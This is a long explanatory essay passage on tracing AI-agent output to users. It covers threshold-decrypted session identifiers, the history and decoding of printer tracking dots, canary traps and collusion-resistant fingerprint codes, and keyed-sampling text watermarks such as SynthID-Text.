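The number of bits a mark can carry may also be the wrong thing to watch, because the records a company keeps matter at least as much. Gowal and colleagues explored storing a compact fingerprint of each generated image in a database and searching it for matches. If such a database also recorded accounts, it could be used to trace an image to a user without any payload.

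### How accountability protects people

People who favour identifying users can also appeal to privacy and safety. An agent attacked Scott Shambaugh by name in a post, while the agent's operator stayed anonymous. A rule that protects only the person behind the agent can leave its target with no remedy. Accurate identifiers might also clear people, for instance by showing that a threatening message came from someone else's account.

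Critics can accept all of this and still answer that a mark naming the company would have told Shambaugh whom to ask, and that the company could then have searched its logs under a court's supervision. The two sides disagree about the cases this would miss, where the company has deleted the conversation or someone has edited the text too heavily to search for it. Nobody has published figures on how common those cases are. If every ChatGPT user carried an account number and courts had reason to identify 8,000 of them a year, the number would serve no purpose for the other 99.999% of ChatGPT's 800 million users.

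The anonymity and linkage arguments are strong against any constant number that many organisations can read, but weaker against one that changes every time and that nobody acting alone can match to an account.

### Identifiers that take several people to open

The simplest compromise leaves the account list with the company and requires a court order before anyone consults it. This is easy to build, but it relies on the company's staff to follow the rule, and it does nothing about linking. A more careful design would work like this:

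1. For each session, the company draws a new number and puts it in the agent's text.
2. It encrypts the account's identity so that no single organisation can decrypt it, and stores the result next to the session number. It keeps no readable copy of the match.
3. When someone reports serious harm, a detector reads the session number.
4. A judge decides whether the evidence justifies identifying the user.
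5. If so, three of five independent key holders, perhaps including a court and a civil liberties group, combine their parts of the key and decrypt that one entry.

If the nurse wrote her anonymous report and her signed emails in different sessions, they would carry different numbers, so the hospital could not link them.

The key holders could use a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Its simplest form lets any two holders recover a secret number, say 7. Someone draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each holder a different point on it, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Two points determine the line and reveal the 7. One point alone doesn't narrow down the number, because lines through it cross the axis at every possible height. Using a parabola instead of a line raises the requirement to three holders. Real systems do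 the same with very large whole numbers, using arithmetic that wraps around like a clock.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* shares this aim and would connect an action to a person only through due process. The approach has a discouraging precedent. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let officials decrypt them by combining two parts of a key, each held by a different agency. Both agencies belonged to the executive branch, so critics doubted that either would refuse the other. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could forge the data field officials needed to find the right key, which would keep the calls encrypted but stop officials from decrypting them. The government eventually gave up the plan.

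Key holders therefore have to be independent of one another, preferably in more than one country, and they should publish how often they open an entry. They can't prevent a legislature from widening the list of offences that justify opening one. They also can't protect users if the company keeps ordinary logs, because its staff could skip the procedure and search those logs for the text. To protect users, the company would have to delete the logs quickly or put them behind the same locks, and losing easy access to them may be the hardest part for it to accept.

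## What printer tracking dots achieved and cost

Almost all colour laser printers and photocopiers hide an identifier on the pages they print in colour, and for years the public did not know. This is the longest-running example of a secret mark applied to every user's pages, so it offers some evidence about how many wrongdoers such a mark catches, whether it stays secret, and whether it is used only for its intended purpose.

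### How the dots work

Xerox developed the first version of the dots in the mid-1980s. Peter Crean, a senior research fellow at the company, said in IT World Canada's *Colour laser printer technology used to track documents* that it did so because several countries were worried about letting it sell machines that could copy banknotes. A chip close to the laser adds the dots just before the page prints. Crean compared the dots to a licence plate and said that "standard mischief" would not get customers around the chip.

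Each dot is about 0.1 mm wide. The dots are yellow because people see yellow poorly against white paper. The pattern repeats across the whole page, so even a piece the size of a banknote contains several copies.

The best-understood pattern comes from Xerox's DocuColor machines. The *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide*, from the American digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), explains how to read it. The dots sit on a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows. The top row and the leftmost column are for catching errors. In each of the other 14 columns, the seven positions below the top row are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the reader adds up the values of the positions that have a dot.

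EFF published the pattern from a page it had printed at a copy shop in San Francisco. These are the columns that matter:

| Column | Dots below the top row | Value | Dot in the top row? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 + 16 + 2 | 50 | No | Minute |
| 5 | 8 + 4 | 12 | Yes | Hour |
| 6 | 16 + 4 + 1 | 21 | No | Day |
| 7 | 4 + 2 | 6 | Yes | Month |
| 8 | 4 + 1 | 5 | Yes | Year (2005) |
| 14 | 16 + 4 + 1 | 21 | No | Serial number, digits 1–2 |
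| 13 | 4 + 1 | 05 | Yes | Serial number, digits 3–4 |
| 12 | 16 + 8 + 4 | 28 | No | Serial number, digits 5–6 |
| 11 | 32 + 16 + 8 + 1 | 57 | Yes | Serial number, digits 7–8 |

So machine number 21052857 printed the page at 12:50 on 21 June 2005, if its clock was right.

The top row makes the number of dots in every column odd. The day column has three dots, so the printer leaves the top position in that column empty. The hour column has two, so the printer adds a third at the top. The leftmost column likewise makes the number of dots odd in every row except the top one.

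If the toner is faint, a reader might miss the dot worth 4 in the day column and read the day as 16 + 1 = 17. The column would then have two dots instead of three, and the row for the 4s would have eight instead of nine. Both counts should be odd, so the mistake must be where that column and row cross. The reader can put the dot back and get 21.

People can sometimes use the dots without learning this layout. In the talk *Decoding Identifying Printer Information*, EFF technologist Schoen (2007) points out that many printers do not record the time and so print the same pattern on every page. Someone who compares two such pages can see that they came from the same machine.

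### The arrangement between manufacturers and governments

In the early 1990s, European central banks feared that colour copiers would soon let ordinary people forge money, and the manufacturers, nearly all of them Japanese, feared regulation. *Tracking dots in printers*, a history that draws mainly on government documents, reports that the manufacturers' trade association, the Japan Business Machine Makers Association, proposed a "voluntary arrangement" that seems to have started in 1993. Each manufacturer would add the dots and send the association a list of its codes every year, and the association would compile the lists for the police.

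This was voluntary only in a loose sense, because Xerox had needed to satisfy governments before it could sell its machines in some countries, and governments were also large customers. A 2004 blog post, *At CNN, "U.S. offers download of new $50 bill"*, quotes a 1998 US government solicitation that the Associated Press had obtained. The solicitation required every colour printer to have a tracing system in case someone got round the separate system that recognises banknotes and stops the machine from copying them.

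To trace a forged note, an officer scanned it into an ordinary PC running a program called Bitmap, which came on a floppy disk. The program apparently identified only the manufacturer. The officer then asked a designated contact at that company which machine had made the note, and used sales records to look for the buyer. By 1998, 23 countries were receiving the disks.

The association planned to control the program tightly. Its draft rules are attached to a letter from the US Bureau of Engraving and Printing (1997), which prints American banknotes, to the Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting. Only a country's central bank or police headquarters could request the program, and the association would check each request with the country's embassy or a secretary of the central banks' working group. Each country would name a custodian, who would have to record every copy and promise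 to keep the program from criminals. The first licence would cost 500,000 yen and each upgrade 200,000 yen.

These rules did more to protect the secret than to protect printer owners. The stated aim was to support criminal investigations of counterfeit copies, but the custodian did not have to promise to use the program only for banknotes or to get a judge's approval before tracing a machine.

Police used the dots to trace more than counterfeit money. In 2003 Europol, the EU's police agency, persuaded governments to fund a central database that would include personal data on people connected with traced machines. By 2007, according to *Tracking dots in printers*, Europol was handling more requests about documents than about forged euros. Many of the documents may have been fake passports or permits, which most people would want the police to trace. But central banks had justified the system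 as a way to protect money, and nobody had asked the public about other uses.

American officials and companies described a narrower practice. Lorelei Pagano, a counterfeiting specialist at the Secret Service, told IT World Canada that the agency used the serial numbers only when someone had alerted it to a forgery. Crean told EFF that Xerox identified machines only in cases of suspected counterfeit currency, and not for letters or pamphlets. Both may have been accurate about their own organisations, but no American law held those organisations to these limits, and neither person could speak for the police in the other countries that had the program.

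### Exposure

The dots stayed secret for about 20 years after Xerox's first version, or 11 years after the wider arrangement began. Claude Code's marker lasted 89 days. Xerox had disclosed a little in the German documentation for one DocuColor model, which Schoen quotes as mentioning a forgery-proof marking system demanded by "numerous governments". A sentence in a technical brochure was evidently not enough to inform the public.

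In October 2004 the Dutch news site Webwereld reported that police were tracing printers this way. Ed Kraszewski, a spokesman for the national police, confirmed it and said the method had been successful. EDRi's *Secret code added to most colour prints* (2004) reports that members of the Dutch parliament then asked the economics minister to list the manufacturers involved and explain the secrecy. The minister agreed that manufacturers should inform their customers but, as EDRi later reported, did not require them to.

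Crean's interview appeared the following month and prompted EFF to investigate. Its supporters sent several hundred sets of test pages from about 100 printer models. The researchers also printed the same page repeatedly on one machine and saw part of the grid stay the same while other parts gradually changed, as a serial number and a clock would. Once they had the pages, they took about a week to work out the DocuColor code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots*. They spent less than $1,000 and photographed the dots with a $60 children's microscope.

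In its announcement, *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*, EFF recalled that Xerox had indicated that only the Secret Service could read the code. That was wrong, and perhaps had been for years. A secret mark without a key protects its users' privacy only until someone studies it, and anyone with a similar microscope and enough pages could have done the same work without telling anybody.

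After one person asked how to turn the dots off and then received a visit from the Secret Service, a project at the MIT Media Lab encouraged others to complain to the manufacturers and ask the same question. Schoen reports that thousands did so. EFF requested the Secret Service's records on the subject in 2005. Two years later, the agency had missed its legal deadline and was still processing the request.

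In 2007 Satu Hassi, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission whether the dots were legal. Frattini replied in *Answer given by Mr Frattini on behalf of the Commission* (2008) that the Commission knew of no national or European law specifically on them. He said that tracing people through their printouts might violate rights to privacy and data protection, but that the information did not necessarily identify anyone. The Register's *Secret printer ID codes may breach EU privacy laws* (2008) notes that Frattini did not say the practice broke any law, because Hassi's question contained no evidence that anyone was using the dots to identify individuals. That evidence would have been hard for her to get, since the police and the manufacturers had it.

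The exposure did not end the practice. EFF found no yellow dots on any of the Oki or Samsung models it tested, but in 2017 it warned in its *List of Printers Which Do or Do Not Display Tracking Dots* that probably all recent colour laser printers have some kind of tracking code, whether or not the dots are visible. Government documents that EFF obtained mention a later method, which apparently shifts dots the printer would print anyway.

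### Did the dots catch anyone?

There seems to be no public record of a named person whose conviction depended on the dots. Kraszewski mentioned successes but gave no details. The best-documented investigation is the one that brought the dots to public attention. Dutch railway police were looking for a gang that was forging train tickets, and *Police can now trace printed materials* (John, 2005) reproduces a report of their search. The officers used the code to identify the printer that had made the tickets, then traced it to a large Dutch distributor. But the distributor's records showed only that the printer had arrived in a batch of about 100. The officers left with sales information for the whole batch, and the report ends with the investigation still under way.

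Other customers would have been easier to find. In 2005 the British retailer Dabs.com told OUT-LAW News that it had not known about the codes but could match a serial number to a delivery address. That match would have led police to whoever received the printer, who might have since sold it or might share it with an office. The copy shop where EFF printed its test page served anyone who walked in. The time of printing could help identify a customer there, but only if the shop kept payment records or camera footage.

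There may well be unpublicised convictions. Police who want to keep a method secret have good reason to use it only to find a suspect, and then to build the court case on other evidence, such as a seized printer or a confession. This makes it very hard for outsiders to judge how useful the dots are. One small clue comes from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing's letter, which says the central banks' working group considered the association's prices reasonable, partly because of the "limited usage of the software". That was in 1997, before good colour printers were common in homes.

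Overall counterfeiting figures do not settle the matter either. *Privacy worries?*, a newspaper column, reports a Secret Service spokesman's statement in 2005 that copiers and printers produced 56% of counterfeit US currency, up from 1% ten years earlier. The dots did not prevent that rise, but colour printers became much cheaper and better over the same period, so the share might have risen even faster without the dots.

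The clearest public success came two decades after the dots were exposed, and it did not involve the police. In 2025, collectors became suspicious of some Pokémon cards that a grading company had certified as prototypes from 1995 and 1996. They examined the tracking dots and found that many of the cards had been printed in 2024. The company acknowledged the problem and asked owners to return the cards for investigation.

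The collectors could do this only because researchers had published ways to read the dots. They did not need to know who had printed the cards, since the date alone showed that they were fakes. The forger either did not know about the dots or did not bother to avoid them, although EFF had explained them online 19 years earlier. This case suggests that some people will not avoid a mark after it becomes public, even when they are forging cards to sell to experts. That weakens the argument for secrecy, which assumes that they will.

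### The arrest of Reality Winner

Many people believe that printer dots led to the arrest of Reality Winner, a contractor for a US intelligence agency who leaked a classified report to the news site The Intercept in 2017. The Intercept published a scan of the report with the dots still on it. Rob Graham of Errata Security decoded them with EFF's tool and showed which printer had produced the pages and when.

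The FBI's account does not mention the dots. Garrick (2017), in *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant*, sets out how investigators found her:

1. On 30 May The Intercept contacted the agency about its story and gave it a copy of the report.
2. The agency noticed that the pages looked creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out.
3. It checked its records and found that six people had printed the report.
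4. It searched those six people's desk computers and found that only Winner had exchanged emails with The Intercept.
5. On 3 June the FBI questioned her at home, and she admitted printing the report and posting it.

The print and email records, followed by her confession, are enough to explain the arrest. EFF also concluded that the dots might have played no part. The dots can't be ruled out, because an affidavit of this kind only has to justify an arrest, and Garrick states that it leaves out some of what he knew. But the case is poor evidence that hidden marks help catch leakers who would otherwise escape.

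The Winner case is better evidence of what a mark can add to logs. The print records left six suspects, and Winner was singled out by emails about a podcast transcript, not the leak, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Federal Government Contractor Has Been Charged With Leaking To The Intercept*. Any of the other five would also have come under suspicion if they had written to The Intercept about a podcast. Checking the dots against the time of each print job could probably have shown which of the six copies The Intercept had received. That might have cleared an innocent colleague as well as confirming who was guilty.

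The case showed journalists that publishing a scan can expose a source. The agency had seen a copy before publication, so publishing the dots probably made no difference to Winner, but they might have exposed a source whose workplace kept poor print records. Winner agreed to a plea deal in 2018 and faced at least five years in prison, according to Sophos News (2018).

### A tool for masking the dots

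In the same month as that plea deal, researchers at Dresden's technical university released a tool to help people avoid being traced. Richter, Escher and colleagues (2018), in *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents*, had examined 1,286 pages from 141 printers, which covered 106 models by 18 manufacturers. Sophos News reports that they found only four kinds of pattern. Many different models evidently share the same few codes. Schoen had suspected in 2007 that a few suppliers of the printers' internal parts were responsible.

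Their tool, DEDA, can find and decode the dots. Users can't stop the chip from adding them, but the tool can make them unreadable by printing extra yellow dots over the pattern. Schoen had listed similar ideas 11 years earlier, including filling every position where a dot might appear, but did not know how to check whether they worked. He did not expect random dots to be enough. The real pattern repeats at regular intervals, so someone can compare the repeats and ignore any dots that don't recur.

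Richter wrote the program for his master's thesis to protect whistleblowers in companies and public bodies. Escher said in TU Dresden's announcement (2018) that few people realise they can be identified through paper as well as through digital media.

The tool arrived 14 years after the public learned of the dots. During that time, whistleblowers could protect themselves only if they knew about the dots. They could use a printer without visible dots, print in black and white, which usually leaves none, or retype the document. A professional counterfeiter had much more reason to learn about the dots than an office worker with a single document to leak.

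### How far the comparison with agents holds

The dots worked as a universal mark because nearly every manufacturer took part. A forger who avoided Canon's printers because of the dots would probably have found similar ones on a Xerox. No similar arrangement covers AI agents, since misusers can turn to open-weight models. A secret identifier from one AI company would therefore catch a smaller share of determined misusers than the dots could.

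Where a mark is added also matters. Printer owners could not easily examine or change a chip next to the laser, whereas Claude Code's marker was in a program that users could take apart. A watermark added on a company's servers is more like the chip, since users see only the result. EFF still worked out the DocuColor code from printed pages alone, but that code had no key and used the same layout on every page, which made it much easier to work out than a well-designed watermark.

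Manufacturers could not remove the dots from printers they had already sold. A printer from 1995 that still works still adds its serial number to what it prints, even if its maker now objects to the practice. Anthropic, by contrast, removed its marker in a routine update within days of the discovery. But an AI company could also use an update to replace a mark that means "an AI made this" with an account number, overnight and for all its customers, who might not notice.

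The largest difference is that AI companies keep records of what the agents they host do, while Canon and Xerox never received copies of what their customers printed. Without the dots, police who had a forged banknote would have had little to connect it to a particular machine. Hosted agents are more like the printers at Winner's workplace than a forger's own printer, because her employer could use its records to find six suspects without reading the dots.

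An account number would also be much quicker to trace than a serial number. The Dutch police had to go from the ticket to the manufacturer to the distributor, and still had about 100 printers left. An AI company could look up an account in seconds. That speed would make a trace more useful in a serious case, but it would also remove the effort that discouraged officials from tracing people over minor matters. Europol's requests spread from banknotes to other documents even though each took some effort.

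## Canary traps and the mathematics of tracing a leak

A canary trap gives each member of a small group a slightly different copy of a document, usually because someone in the group has already leaked. Printer dots, by contrast, mark every customer's pages in case one customer is a forger. Novelist Tom Clancy coined the name "canary trap" in *Patriot Games* (1987), though intelligence agencies were already using the method. This should be the easiest setting for secret marks, because there are few suspects and whoever sets the trap controls every copy.

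### A trap with 20 recipients

Suppose a company sends a confidential memo to 20 managers. Its author finds five places where either of two words would do: "start" or "begin", "about" or "roughly", "big" or "large", "help" or "assist", and "fast" or "quickly". Five pairs give 2^5 = 32 versions, enough for each manager to get a different one, while four pairs would give only 16. She numbers the managers from 1 to 20, writes each number as five binary digits, one for each pair, and uses the second word of a pair wherever its digit is 1.

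If a newspaper prints the whole memo, she can read the leaker's number from the five words. If it quotes only a sentence containing "start" and "roughly", the eight managers numbered 8 to 15 remain under suspicion. Clancy's hero avoids this problem by writing lurid summary paragraphs that reporters will want to quote word for word.

The trap breaks down when two managers compare copies. Managers 11 and 13 would find that theirs differ in only two places:

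| Copy | Binary | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Manager 11 | 01011 | start, roughly, big, assist, quickly |
| Manager 13 | 01101 | start, roughly, large, help, quickly |
| A mixture of the two | 01111 | start, roughly, large, assist, quickly |

The mixture is manager 15's version, so if the leakers release it, the company will accuse someone who had no part in the leak. The only other mixture they can make, with "big" and "help", is manager 9's version.

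### Tesla's emails

In 2008 the blog Valleywag published a letter from a Tesla employee revealing that the company had only about $9 million in cash. Elon Musk later wrote that Tesla had found the leaker by sending everyone what looked like the same email, with each copy coded by using one or two spaces between sentences. The Intercept (2022) calculated that a nine-sentence email could have up to 512 versions, enough to give each of Tesla's fewer than 400 employees a different one. According to NDTV, Musk said those caught "were invited to further their career elsewhere".

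The trap may not have worked as Musk remembers. The Intercept found two other accounts of the same investigation. In Ashlee Vance's biography, Musk retyped the letter and searched the printer logs for a document of similar size. The Sunday Times and Gawker reported that investigators took fingerprints from a printout left near a copier. The spacing story also fits the leak poorly. A code in the company's emails would only identify someone who passed one on, but the employee had written the letter.

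Another trap at Tesla reportedly failed. According to a 2009 Gawker report that The Intercept cites, Musk sent each employee a slightly different wording of an email, with "I am" in some copies and "I'm" in others. Marking the wording is better than marking the spacing because the mark survives if the leaker retypes the text. But Tesla's general counsel apparently forwarded his own copy to the whole company. Employees could then compare it with theirs or leak his version, which would have implicated him instead of the leaker.

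### Coleen Rooney's planted stories

One trap led to a libel trial, where a judge examined it in detail. Coleen Rooney, the wife of former England footballer Wayne Rooney, had a private Instagram account with more than 300 followers. Her posts kept reaching The Sun, and she suspected Rebekah Vardy, another footballer's wife. In 2019 she posted invented stories that only Vardy's account could see. Unlike the 20 managers, the other followers received no version.

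That October, Rooney announced that three of the stories had appeared in The Sun and that they had come from "Rebekah Vardy's account". Vardy sued her. Steyn (2022), in *Vardy v Rooney*, dismissed the claim, finding that Vardy and her agent, Caroline Watt, had together leaked Rooney's posts. But only two of the three stories supported that finding:

| What Rooney posted | What The Sun published | Outcome in court |
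|---|---|---|
| A trip to find out about choosing a baby's sex | The same story, four months later | Vardy was party to the leak |
| A hint about work in Australia, meant to suggest the show *I'm a Celebrity* | A story about other television work | Rooney conceded that Vardy was not the source |
| A flood in the basement of her new house | The same story, six days later | Vardy was party to the leak |

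The false match is not very surprising, because Rooney posted more than 50 stories in the second stage of the trap, The Sun often wrote about her, and a hint about television work could fit many articles. The paper would have been much less likely to invent the same flood by chance.

Rooney also found it hard to control who saw her posts. Another follower saw each of her two test posts before Rooney had blocked everyone but Vardy. Steyn refused to rely on a different leak, about a weekend away with friends, because one of the friends had shown the same pictures to her own roughly 800 followers.

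Even a perfect match would have led only to an account that Watt also used. Vardy argued that if Watt had leaked anything, she had done so without Vardy's knowledge. Steyn rejected this, relying heavily on messages between the two women. The High Court of Justice's summary of the judgment, *Rebekah Vardy -v- Coleen Rooney* (2022), reports that the court also found the loss of their original messages was deliberate. An AI company that traced a mark to an account shared by several programmers would also have to work out which of them was responsible, and it might have no messages to help.

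The trap worked even though its targets suspected it. On the day of the first planted story, Vardy wrote to Watt that Rooney might have posted it "to see if anyone gives it to the media". In August she was "100%" sure that some other posts were a test. The flood story still reached The Sun in October. This suggests, like the Pokémon forger's failure to avoid printer dots, that a mark can catch some people even if it isn't completely secret.

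Steyn also criticised the way Rooney made the accusation. Rooney's alternative defence, that publishing it was in the public interest, failed because she had not given Vardy a chance to respond first. Vardy received vile abuse after the accusation, and would have received much the same abuse if all three matches had been coincidences.

### Genius and the apostrophes

The lyrics website Genius suspected that Google was copying its fans' song transcriptions and displaying them in search results. In 2016, Genius began marking some songs with a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes to show the copying. Twenty-two of the apostrophes spelled REDHANDED in Morse code when read as dots and dashes. If a coin toss had decided each apostrophe, a text would match the pattern about once in 4 million times. Claude Code's marker later used the same two characters.

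Genius described its tests in a complaint that accompanies the Second Circuit's ruling in *Genius Media Group Inc. v. Google LLC* (2022). In late 2018 it marked 301 songs. Google displayed lyrics for 271 of them, and 116 of those, or 43%, had the mark.

The Wall Street Journal revealed the trick in June 2019, and the apostrophe pattern soon vanished from Google's results. Genius then secretly added a second mark that spelled GENIUS in unusual space characters. Some songs carried both marks, and in many of these, Google's copy had lost the apostrophe pattern but still had the unusual spaces. If the complaint is accurate, this is good evidence that secrecy helps a mark survive, because somebody seems to have removed the mark they knew about and missed the other. The case ended before a trial, so no court tested the allegations.

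Every visitor to Genius saw the same marks, so the marks did not show who had copied the lyrics. Google told Genius that the lyrics had come from LyricFind, which supplied them under licence, and Salgar (2019) denied in *How we help you find lyrics in Google Search* that Google scraped websites for lyrics. LyricFind suggested that its staff had "unknowingly sourced Genius lyrics from another location", according to Music Business Worldwide's *LyricFind*. Genius could have tested that explanation by showing each visitor a different pattern, as in a canary trap.

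Genius sued both companies for at least $50 million and lost. It did not own the copyright in the lyrics, so it relied mainly on its terms of service and on unfair competition law. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that copyright law overrode those claims. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023, as Techdirt's *Supreme Court Rejects Genius’ Preposterously Stupid Lawsuit Against Google* (2023) reported. According to Complete Music Update, the government's lawyer had advised the court not to take the case, partly because it was unclear whether Genius could prove it had ever had a valid contract with Google.

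### Coded film prints

Film studios use canary traps on a larger scale. In 1982 Kodak and the American studios' trade association developed a pattern of small dots for cinema prints. Each print has its own pattern, so investigators can trace a pirated copy to the cinema that showed it, though not to the person who recorded it. A later system for digital films, CineFence, hides 35 bits in every five minutes of film, enough for about 34 billion different values.

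In a well-known case from 2004, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences expelled the actor Carmine Caridi after investigators traced pirated films to marked preview tapes that studios had sent him as an Oscar voter. He had sent the tapes to another man, who copied them. As with Rooney's trap, the mark identified the first recipient, and investigators needed other evidence to find out what happened next.

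### Codes that survive collusion

In the memo example, two managers could defeat the trap by comparing copies. Cryptographers study this problem as traitor tracing, a term from a 1994 paper by Benny Chor, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor. They were concerned with pay television, where subscribers might combine the keys in their decoders to build a pirate decoder.

A simple version of their method uses a table of keys with, say, 100 rows and 8 keys in each row. Every subscriber gets one randomly chosen key from each row, and a decoder needs a key from every row to unlock the broadcast. If two subscribers build a pirate decoder, at least one of them must supply 50 or more of the decoder's 100 keys. An innocent subscriber's keys would match the decoder's in only 12 or 13 rows on average. The broadcaster can therefore examine the pirate decoder and accuse the subscriber with the most matches.

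This does not help if a subscriber records the film and shares the recording, which contains no keys. In 1995 Dan Boneh and James Shaw studied marks in the content itself. They assumed that colluders can find and change a mark only where their copies differ, as managers 11 and 13 did. They proved that with two-way choices, no code can always identify a colluder without some risk of accusing an innocent person.

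The memo shows why. Manager 14's version is 01110. Version 01111 could have come from manager 15 alone, or from managers 11 and 13, 11 and 14, or 13 and 14 combining their copies. No manager appears in all four possibilities, so the company can't safely accuse anyone.

Boneh and Shaw's solution was to accept a tiny risk of error and use many more positions. For three recipients, the simplest form of their code could have 20 positions in two blocks of ten, mixed together in a secret order:

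| Recipient | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| A | All 1s | All 1s |
| B | All 0s | All 1s |
| C | All 0s | All 0s |

Only A has 1s in the first block, so a 1 there means that A took part. Only C has 0s in the second block, so a 0 there means that C took part. If the leaked copy has neither, it is B's version. A and C could make that version only by guessing which ten of the 20 positions belong to the first block, and they would succeed about once in 185,000 attempts. Without collusion, two positions would have been enough to tell three people apart.

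This code becomes very long when there are many recipients. Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, shortened it to roughly the square root of the length that Boneh and Shaw needed. His method works as follows:

1. For each position, the sender secretly picks a probability *p*, usually close to 0 or 1.
2. Each recipient gets a 1 in that position with probability *p*, and otherwise a 0.
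3. When a copy leaks, the sender looks at the positions where it has a 1 and scores every recipient. A recipient who also has a 1 gains √((1−*p*)/*p*) points, and one who has a 0 loses √(*p*/(1−*p*)) points.
4. The sender accuses anyone whose total is above a threshold.

Sharing a rare 1 with the leaked copy is therefore strong evidence. If *p* is 0.1, a match adds 3 points to a recipient's score and a mismatch subtracts a third of a point. An innocent recipient has a 10% chance of a match, so the average change is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0. Innocent recipients' scores stay near zero, while at least one colluder's score should keep growing.

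Tardos's formula for the number of positions is:

*m* = 100 *c*² ⌈ln(1/*ε*)⌉

Here *m* is the number of two-way choices, *c* is the largest number of colluders the code has to withstand, and *ε* is the highest acceptable chance of accusing a given innocent person. The formula rounds the natural logarithm of 1/*ε* up to a whole number, then multiplies it by 100 and by the square of *c*. If *ε* is one in a million, the logarithm is about 13.8, which rounds up to 14. The code then needs 100 × 4 × 14 = 5,600 two-way choices for two colluders and 140,000 for ten.

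The one-in-a-million chance of a false accusation applies to each innocent person separately. Among 20 managers, the chance of accusing any innocent person is at most about 20 in a million. But if a company checked one leaked text against 800 million accounts, it could expect to accuse as many as 800 innocent people. A universal mark therefore needs a much stricter test than a canary trap. Reducing the chance of even one false accusation to one in a million would make the code only two and a half times as long, going from 5,600 to 14,000 positions.

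Later work showed that Tardos's code was longer than necessary. *Improved Versions of Tardos’ Fingerprinting Scheme*, by Blayer and Tassa, cut the length by a factor of about four, which would reduce 5,600 positions to about 1,400. *Binary and q-ary Tardos codes, revisited* (Skoric and Oosterwijk, 2012) tightened the proofs a little further. But Tardos had shown that no code can be shorter than his by more than a constant factor, so doubling the number of colluders still makes the code about four times as long.

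Some codes avoid false accusations altogether by using more than two variants at each position. According to *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, one of these withstands only two colluders, and another needs an impractically large number of variants.

Even 1,400 positions are far more than a memo can hold, and a two-hour film has room for only 840 bits at CineFence's rate. People who set canary traps therefore usually have to hope that recipients will not compare copies. That hope is reasonable if each recipient would be afraid to tell the others they were planning a leak. It is less reasonable for AI accounts, because one person can open several and compare them without trusting anybody.

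### Confidants and customers

A canary trap is easiest to defend when the recipients have a duty of confidence. The 20 managers agreed to keep company documents private, so the mark reveals who broke that agreement. The Second Circuit noted that copyright law does not override unfair competition claims based on a breach of confidence, but Genius had no confidential relationship with the visitors to its public website.

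An AI company's customers have no similar duty to keep what an agent writes for them secret. A programmer can publish a bug fix the agent wrote for her anywhere and under any name. If agents hid account numbers in their work, those numbers would mostly identify people who had done nothing wrong.

Rooney also suspected a specific account because of earlier leaks, and she limited her trap to it. She ran the trap for about two days in April and eight weeks from August. A company that marked every customer's work would be marking the work of many people, nearly all of whom it had no reason to suspect, and it would have no obvious time to stop.

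A canary trap also poses less risk to innocent people. If a manager keeps her memo private, nobody will check its wording, whereas the programmer's mark would be public along with her work.

Not every canary trap meets these conditions. Musk's emails reportedly went to all of Tesla's staff, most of whom cannot have been under suspicion. A duty of confidence can also conflict with the public interest, and a trap exposes a whistleblower as easily as someone selling gossip. People thinking of buying a Tesla in 2008, for example, might have had good reason to want to know that the company was running out of money.

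Marking only the AI accounts that a company already suspects of reselling would be closer to Rooney's trap than to printer dots. Resellers have usually accepted terms that forbid reselling. A short account number would be enough to trace an answer if the resellers passed it on whole. If they spliced together answers from 100 accounts, Tardos's original formula would require 14 million positions to catch them with the same one-in-a-million error rate.

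## How an identifier is carried in an agent's words and choices

Someone setting a canary trap has to find places in a memo where "start" would do as well as "begin". A language model chooses between such words all the time, and an agent also chooses between actions. An identifier hidden in these choices has to carry enough information to be useful, and few people would want it to make the agent worse at its job.

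### Choosing words with a secret key

When a language model writes, it gives each possible next word a probability, and the software normally uses a random number to pick one. In keyed sampling, the software calculates that number from a secret key and the few words before it. The numbers still look random to anyone without the key, but someone who has it can recalculate them for a finished text and check whether the words fit them.

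Anthropic compares this to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game is just as unpredictable for the players, but someone who knew pi could look at the moves afterwards and work out where they came from.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a method of this kind in 2022, and SynthID-Text, which Anthropic adapted for Claude, is another. SynthID-Text changes only how the software picks words, so developers don't need to retrain the model. According to Google's developer guide, the software doesn't mark repeated sequences of words. The same words would give the same numbers again, so marking them would add little new evidence.

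Keyed sampling can also make a model's answers less varied, because the same key and the same preceding words always give the same numbers. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe TextSeal, a watermark from Meta that uses two keys to restore some of that variety. Their detector gives more weight to words where the model had a real choice, and they report that it detects marked text better than SynthID-Text does.

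### A tournament between words

SynthID-Text holds a small knockout tournament for each word. Raschka (2026), in slides on Claude's watermark, illustrates it with the sentence "The weather today is cold and…". The key and the preceding words give each candidate three binary digits, one for each round:

| Next word | Model's probability | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
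| overcast | 30% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| gloomy | 15% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cloudy | 5% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The software draws eight entrants according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word usually enters several times. Suppose it draws "grey" four times, "overcast" three times and "gloomy" once. In each match, the word with the higher digit for that round wins, and chance settles any ties:

1. In round 1, "grey" beats "overcast" in two matches and meets itself in another. "Overcast" and "gloomy" tie, and "overcast" happens to win.
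2. In round 2, "overcast" beats "grey", and "grey" meets itself in the other match.
3. In round 3, "grey" beats "overcast", so the software writes "grey".

These digits raise the chance of "grey" from 50% to 82%. After different preceding words, "grey" would have different digits and might be less likely than usual. Averaged over all possible digits, "grey" still has a 50% chance, and the other words also keep their original probabilities. *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, 2026) analyses this version and another that changes these average probabilities.

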